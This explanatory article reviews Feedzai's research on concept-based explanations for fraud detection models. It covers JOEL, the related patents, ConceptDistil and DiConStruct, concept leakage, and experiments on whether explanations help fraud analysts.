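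The comparison was feasible. In *DiConStruct*, another Feedzai paper, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) trained two ordinary fraud classifiers on 4.8 million payments to an online retailer. One was a neural network and the other used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Like Belém and colleagues, they measured recall at a 5% false positive rate.

### How reliable is the ranking of strategies?

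The difference in recall between the baseline and the other models is too large to be an accident of the test data. The differences among the other strategies are less certain. The researchers used 842 of the roughly 1,300 hand-labelled payments for training, which left about 460 for validation and testing. Even if all 460 were used for testing, and 37% were fraudulent, there would be about 170 frauds and 290 legitimate payments. A 5% false positive rate would then mean 14 or 15 false alarms, so a few unusual customers could noticeably change the results. The concept scores are probably even less reliable, because some of the 14 concepts may apply to very few of these payments.

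The way models were selected also favoured two-stage learning. The researchers appear to have used results on the hand-labelled test payments to choose which pre-trained models to fine-tune, and then evaluated the fine-tuned versions on the same payments. The two-stage models also got a second search over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, so they had more chances to score well on the test set by luck.

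Belém and colleagues concluded that no single strategy suits every case and the choice depends on how much a company values each task. They called for further comparisons of two-stage and hybrid learning, using more random seeds, a wider range of network settings, and different shares of expert labels in the hybrid batches.

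## 2021 to 2026: patents, redesigns and outside evidence

Feedzai obtained US patents on JOEL's structure and the 2021 training strategies. But by 2022, its researchers were working on a different design that explains an existing fraud model instead of replacing it.

### The two patents

The US patent office granted the first patent, US 11,392,954, in July 2022. Its abstract describes a network whose concept layer feeds its decision layer (reproduced in the European Patent Office's record of *Hierarchical Machine Learning Model for Performing & Decision Task*, 2023). The second, US 11,544,471, followed in January 2023 and covers training. Belém is listed first among its four inventors, with Balayan, Saleiro and Pedro Bizarro.

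The main patent claim by Belém and colleagues covers combining automatically generated concept labels, such as those from fraud rules, with expert labels to train one model. The model outputs both a decision and at least one concept. Further claims cover the two-stage and hybrid strategies from the 2021 paper, uses in money laundering and account takeover, and decision trees and other kinds of model that the researchers had not tried. The concept layer that feeds the decision appears only in a dependent claim, as an optional detail, so the main claim could also cover a network that predicts fraud and concepts side by side.

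The second patent cites concept bottleneck models and also TED, which the workshop papers had left out. In Europe, a search report on the first patent's application, published in November 2023, listed a 2020 paper on a "hierarchical explainable network" for fraud detection. The examiners put it in a category for documents that may on their own show that a claim is not new or not inventive.

Feedzai includes both patents in its public list and writes that its patents have a "tangible positive impact on our solutions", but it doesn't name a product that uses either one, and a patent alone doesn't show that a company uses the invention. The company's papers on concept-based explanations report experiments on stored payments but no live use.

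### Why Feedzai changed the design

Feedzai's researchers changed the design because they thought models like JOEL sacrificed fraud-detection performance. An appendix to *ConceptDistil* includes the comparison missing from the 2021 paper. Bento and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 4.8 million payments and measured recall at a 5% false positive rate. LightGBM caught 68.31% of frauds, an ordinary neural network 65.55%, and a network that bases its decisions on concepts 60.59%.

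Out of 1,000 frauds, the concept network would catch about 50 fewer than the ordinary network and 77 fewer than LightGBM. Part of the gap to LightGBM comes from its use of decision trees, which often outperform neural networks on tabular data, rather than from the use of concepts. JOEL can't use decision trees because its layers have to be trained together.

ConceptDistil leaves the fraud model unchanged and trains a second network, the explainer, to imitate its score. One part of the explainer predicts the concepts in a payment, and the other gives each concept a weight for that payment. The weighted concept scores add up to an estimate of the fraud model's score. An analyst could see which concepts are present and how much each contributes to the estimate.

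The weights are always positive and sum to one, so even a concept that indicates a legitimate payment adds to the fraud score. In an invented example, the concept scores are 0.8 for "Suspicious Device", 0.4 for "Suspicious Email" and 0.7 for "Good Customer History", with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimated fraud score is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.67, of which the customer's good history contributes 0.07. JOEL's decision layer could count such a concept against fraud, but this explainer can only give it very little weight.

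The source of the labels changed too. Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 payments with six concepts, and the researchers used 1,934 of them to train the Concept Teachers, which are random forests (models that combine many decision trees). The fraud rules each payment triggered, which had previously supplied the labels, were now among the teachers' inputs, along with any decision made by a human reviewer. The teachers then estimated the probability of each concept for 460,000 payments that the existing fraud system had found hard to classify.

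On 506 test payments labelled by analysts, the teachers had a mean AUC of 75.72%. A network trained on the teachers' labels to predict only concepts reached 78.12% without using the rule triggers or reviewers' decisions. JOEL's mean was about 60% after human teaching, but it was measured on different payments and a different set of concepts. The later set kept only "Good Customer History" from JOEL's three signs of a legitimate payment.

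Bento and colleagues compared three versions of ConceptDistil, using two single-task networks as baselines. The default version trains both parts together. Its imitation task can interfere with the concepts, so the two-stage version trains the concept part first and then leaves it unchanged. The "no gradient" version trains both parts at once but prevents imitation errors from altering the concept part.

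| Explainer | Fidelity to LightGBM | Concept AUC | Fidelity to neural network | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 93.31% | – | 98.44% | – |
| Concepts only | – | 78.12% | – | 78.12% |
| ConceptDistil, default | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| ConceptDistil, two-stage | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |
| ConceptDistil, no gradient | 87.20% | 76.28% | 95.26% | 77.58% |

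Fidelity here is 100% minus the average gap between the two scores. At 91.43%, the explainer's estimate is off by an average of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could matter for payments near a decision threshold. The trade-off between the tasks remains, but it now affects only the explanation, not fraud detection. The explainer also fits the neural network better than it fits LightGBM, which is the stronger fraud model and so the one a company would more likely choose.

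### DiConStruct adds links between concepts

ConceptDistil treats concepts as separate contributions to a score, but in *DiConStruct*, Moreira and colleagues allowed one concept to influence another. They describe the two workshop papers as a "CBM-like approach" (CBM stands for concept bottleneck model) and credit them with extending concept-based explanations to tabular data.

DiConStruct starts from a graph whose arrows run between concepts and from concepts to the fraud model's score. Experts can draw the graph, but in the experiments three causal discovery algorithms inferred it from the data. The explainer first estimates the evidence for each concept from the payment alone, then adds the influence of any concepts whose arrows point to it. To measure a concept's effect, it sets the concept to present or absent and recalculates the fraud score. In one example, "Suspicious Device" contributed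 most to a fraud prediction, and the lack of a good customer history made several suspicious concepts more likely.

The simpler "global" version, which uses the same link strengths for every payment, had a fidelity of 96.62% to a neural network fraud model. A concept bottleneck model trained to imitate the same scores reached 96.19%. The "local" version, which adjusts the links for each payment, reached 99.27%. However, the local version's inputs include the fraud model's score, which is the number it is supposed to reproduce.

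The causal links made little difference to these results. Moreira and colleagues also tried a trivial graph in which every concept points to the fraud score and none points to another concept. Its fidelity was 96.37% in the global version and 99.37% in the local one. The links may still make an explanation more informative, but only if they are correct, and high fidelity does not show that they are.

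Concept accuracy was between 82% and 83% for every version, about the same as a program would score by always answering "absent". This is because each of the six concepts was present, on average, in only about 18% of the hand-labelled payments. ConceptDistil's AUCs are better evidence that Feedzai's models can recognise concepts at all.

The paper also includes a concept bottleneck model trained to detect fraud directly. Its recall was 47.47%, compared with 63.35% for the ordinary neural network. This gap is much larger than the five-point loss in *ConceptDistil*, but the comparison may be uneven. Moreira and colleagues trained and tested their baselines on the hard-to-classify payments, while the ordinary models learned from the full dataset. LightGBM's recall is the same 68.31% that Bento and colleagues measured on the full test set. The five-point figure is probably the better estimate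 of the loss from JOEL's design.

### Do the concepts explain the decision?

According to the second patent, JOEL's structure "guarantees that a decision is only calculated based on a semantic layer", the concept layer. The decision is calculated only from the scores in that layer, but the structure does not guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after, as Balayan and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020.

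Through concept leakage, a concept's score can carry unrelated information even when the concept prediction counts as correct. For example, two payments may both have ordinary email addresses, but one comes from a card with an unusual burst of purchases, which no concept covers. In training, the network may learn to score "Suspicious Email" at 0.1 for the ordinary payment and 0.4 for the unusual one. Both scores are below the display threshold of 0.5, so the analyst sees no email warning for either payment, and both concept predictions count as correct.

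The decision layer still uses the difference. If it multiplies the email score by 5 and everything else adds up to −1, the totals are −0.5 and 1, which give fraud scores of 0.38 and 0.73. The purchases have nearly doubled the fraud score through a concept about email, without changing the displayed explanation.

Training pushes JOEL strongly to do this, because the concepts only weakly separate fraud from legitimate payments. In the payments labelled for ConceptDistil, analysts marked "Suspicious Device" on 21% of frauds and 9% of legitimate payments. For "Suspicious Delivery" the figures were 31% and 20%. These were hard cases, and the concepts may separate fraud more clearly among ordinary payments. Even so, a network that could pass on only whether each concept was present would struggle to catch 60% of frauds at a 5% false positive rate.

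One remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the decision layer. In the example, both email scores would become 0 and the two payments would get the same fraud score. Moreira and colleagues discuss this option, citing a 2022 study of leakage by Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez. Rounding should reduce accuracy only slightly if the concepts cover everything relevant to the decision, but Moreira and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption. They expected DiConStruct's structure to reduce leakage somewhat and left measuring it to future work.

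In the two-stage and no-gradient versions of ConceptDistil, the concept part is never trained on the fraud score, so training doesn't push it to leak extra information through its concept scores. When imitating LightGBM, these versions had fidelities three to four points lower than the default version's. The default version may therefore have been leaking, although nobody has checked this directly.

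Separate explainers also have a faithfulness problem, because they can predict the fraud model's score closely without showing why the model produced it. The part of ConceptDistil that chooses the weights uses all the payment's original features. If the fraud model gives a score of 0.5 and two concepts score 0.2 and 0.8, equal weights reproduce the 0.5 exactly, whether or not the fraud model relied on anything like those concepts.

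In the DiConStruct paper, for example, Moreira and colleagues compared two explainers of the same fraud model, both with fidelity above 90%. One gave each concept almost the same effect in every payment, while the other's effects varied widely between payments. They cannot both be accurate accounts of how the model works.

### A concept-only fraud model in 2026

*Deployment-Oriented Interpretable Fraud Detection via Hybrid Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026), a study from Konkuk University in South Korea, tested how useful human-readable summaries are to a fraud model. The researchers took a public benchmark of about 590,000 online transactions and calculated 63 "concepts" for each, such as how often a device had appeared before with other customers. Their interpretable model learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so a reader can inspect each input's contribution.

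They measured performance with PR-AUC, which is higher the better a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments. The model using only concepts scored 0.189. A model using eight of the original variables scored 0.372, and a hybrid of the two scored 0.407. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.478. The researchers concluded that a concept-only model was "too restrictive".

This supports Feedzai's reason for changing its approach, but it doesn't test JOEL. The 63 concepts are fixed calculations that use no analyst labels, whereas JOEL's network computes its concept scores from all the payment's features. Training cannot add other evidence to the fixed calculations, so the model cannot compensate for what its concepts omit. A leaking network could detect more fraud because its concept scores can carry that extra evidence. The hybrid performed better but was harder to interpret,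 because its two most influential original variables are anonymised. An analyst could see how much they contributed but not what they meant.

### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Belém also worked on an experiment that measured how explanations affected analysts' decisions. Jesus, Belém and colleagues introduced a procedure called XAI Test in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) and applied it with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the fraud model's score as well. They then reviewed 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a related method for models built from decision trees.

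In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and 500 payments per condition. They also added two controls, one with explanations that listed random features and one with explanations that listed plainly irrelevant features.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
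|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

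In 2021, analysts were most accurate when they saw no output from the model. Seeing the model's score made them faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, to near the 50% expected from guessing. The drop was statistically significant only at the study's lenient 10% level (p = 0.08). Explanations seemed to recover five to nine points, but the gain was not significant.

In the follow-up, the score improved accuracy, reversing the earlier result. One likely reason is the mix of payments. Jesus and colleagues used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual rate of 15% for payments sent to review. Analysts used to seeing mostly legitimate payments may have approved too many in the first experiment.

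Accuracy is a poor measure at the realistic rate, however, because approving every payment would be 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the payment's value, and a wrongly blocked order as costing 0.8 times its value. Losses were 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, which was not a significant difference. Losses with the three real explanation methods ranged from 9.7% to 11.6%, and random features did about as well, at 9.0%.

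The score did save analysts time in the second experiment, 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts passing fewer payments to a senior colleague, which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes each time. Explanations slowed analysts down again, but analysts felt more confident with them, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone. In the published version, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) reported "no evidence for the utility" of the explanation methods they tested.

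Both experiments had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Neither tested JOEL or any other concept-based explanation. Jesus and colleagues were working with a live system's fraud model and did not have permission to change it, which ruled out a method that replaces the model. ConceptDistil and DiConStruct could have been used without changing the model, but their papers include no test with analysts either. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* that the expense of such studies limits how many explanation methods researchers can evaluate.

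Interviews after the second experiment suggest how analysts might respond to concepts. The analysts wanted explanations they could check against the payment data and their team's usual reasoning, along with a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. Concepts chosen with analysts' help might be easier to check this way than lists of features. But one analyst had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, and others could do the same if a model often named the wrong concepts.
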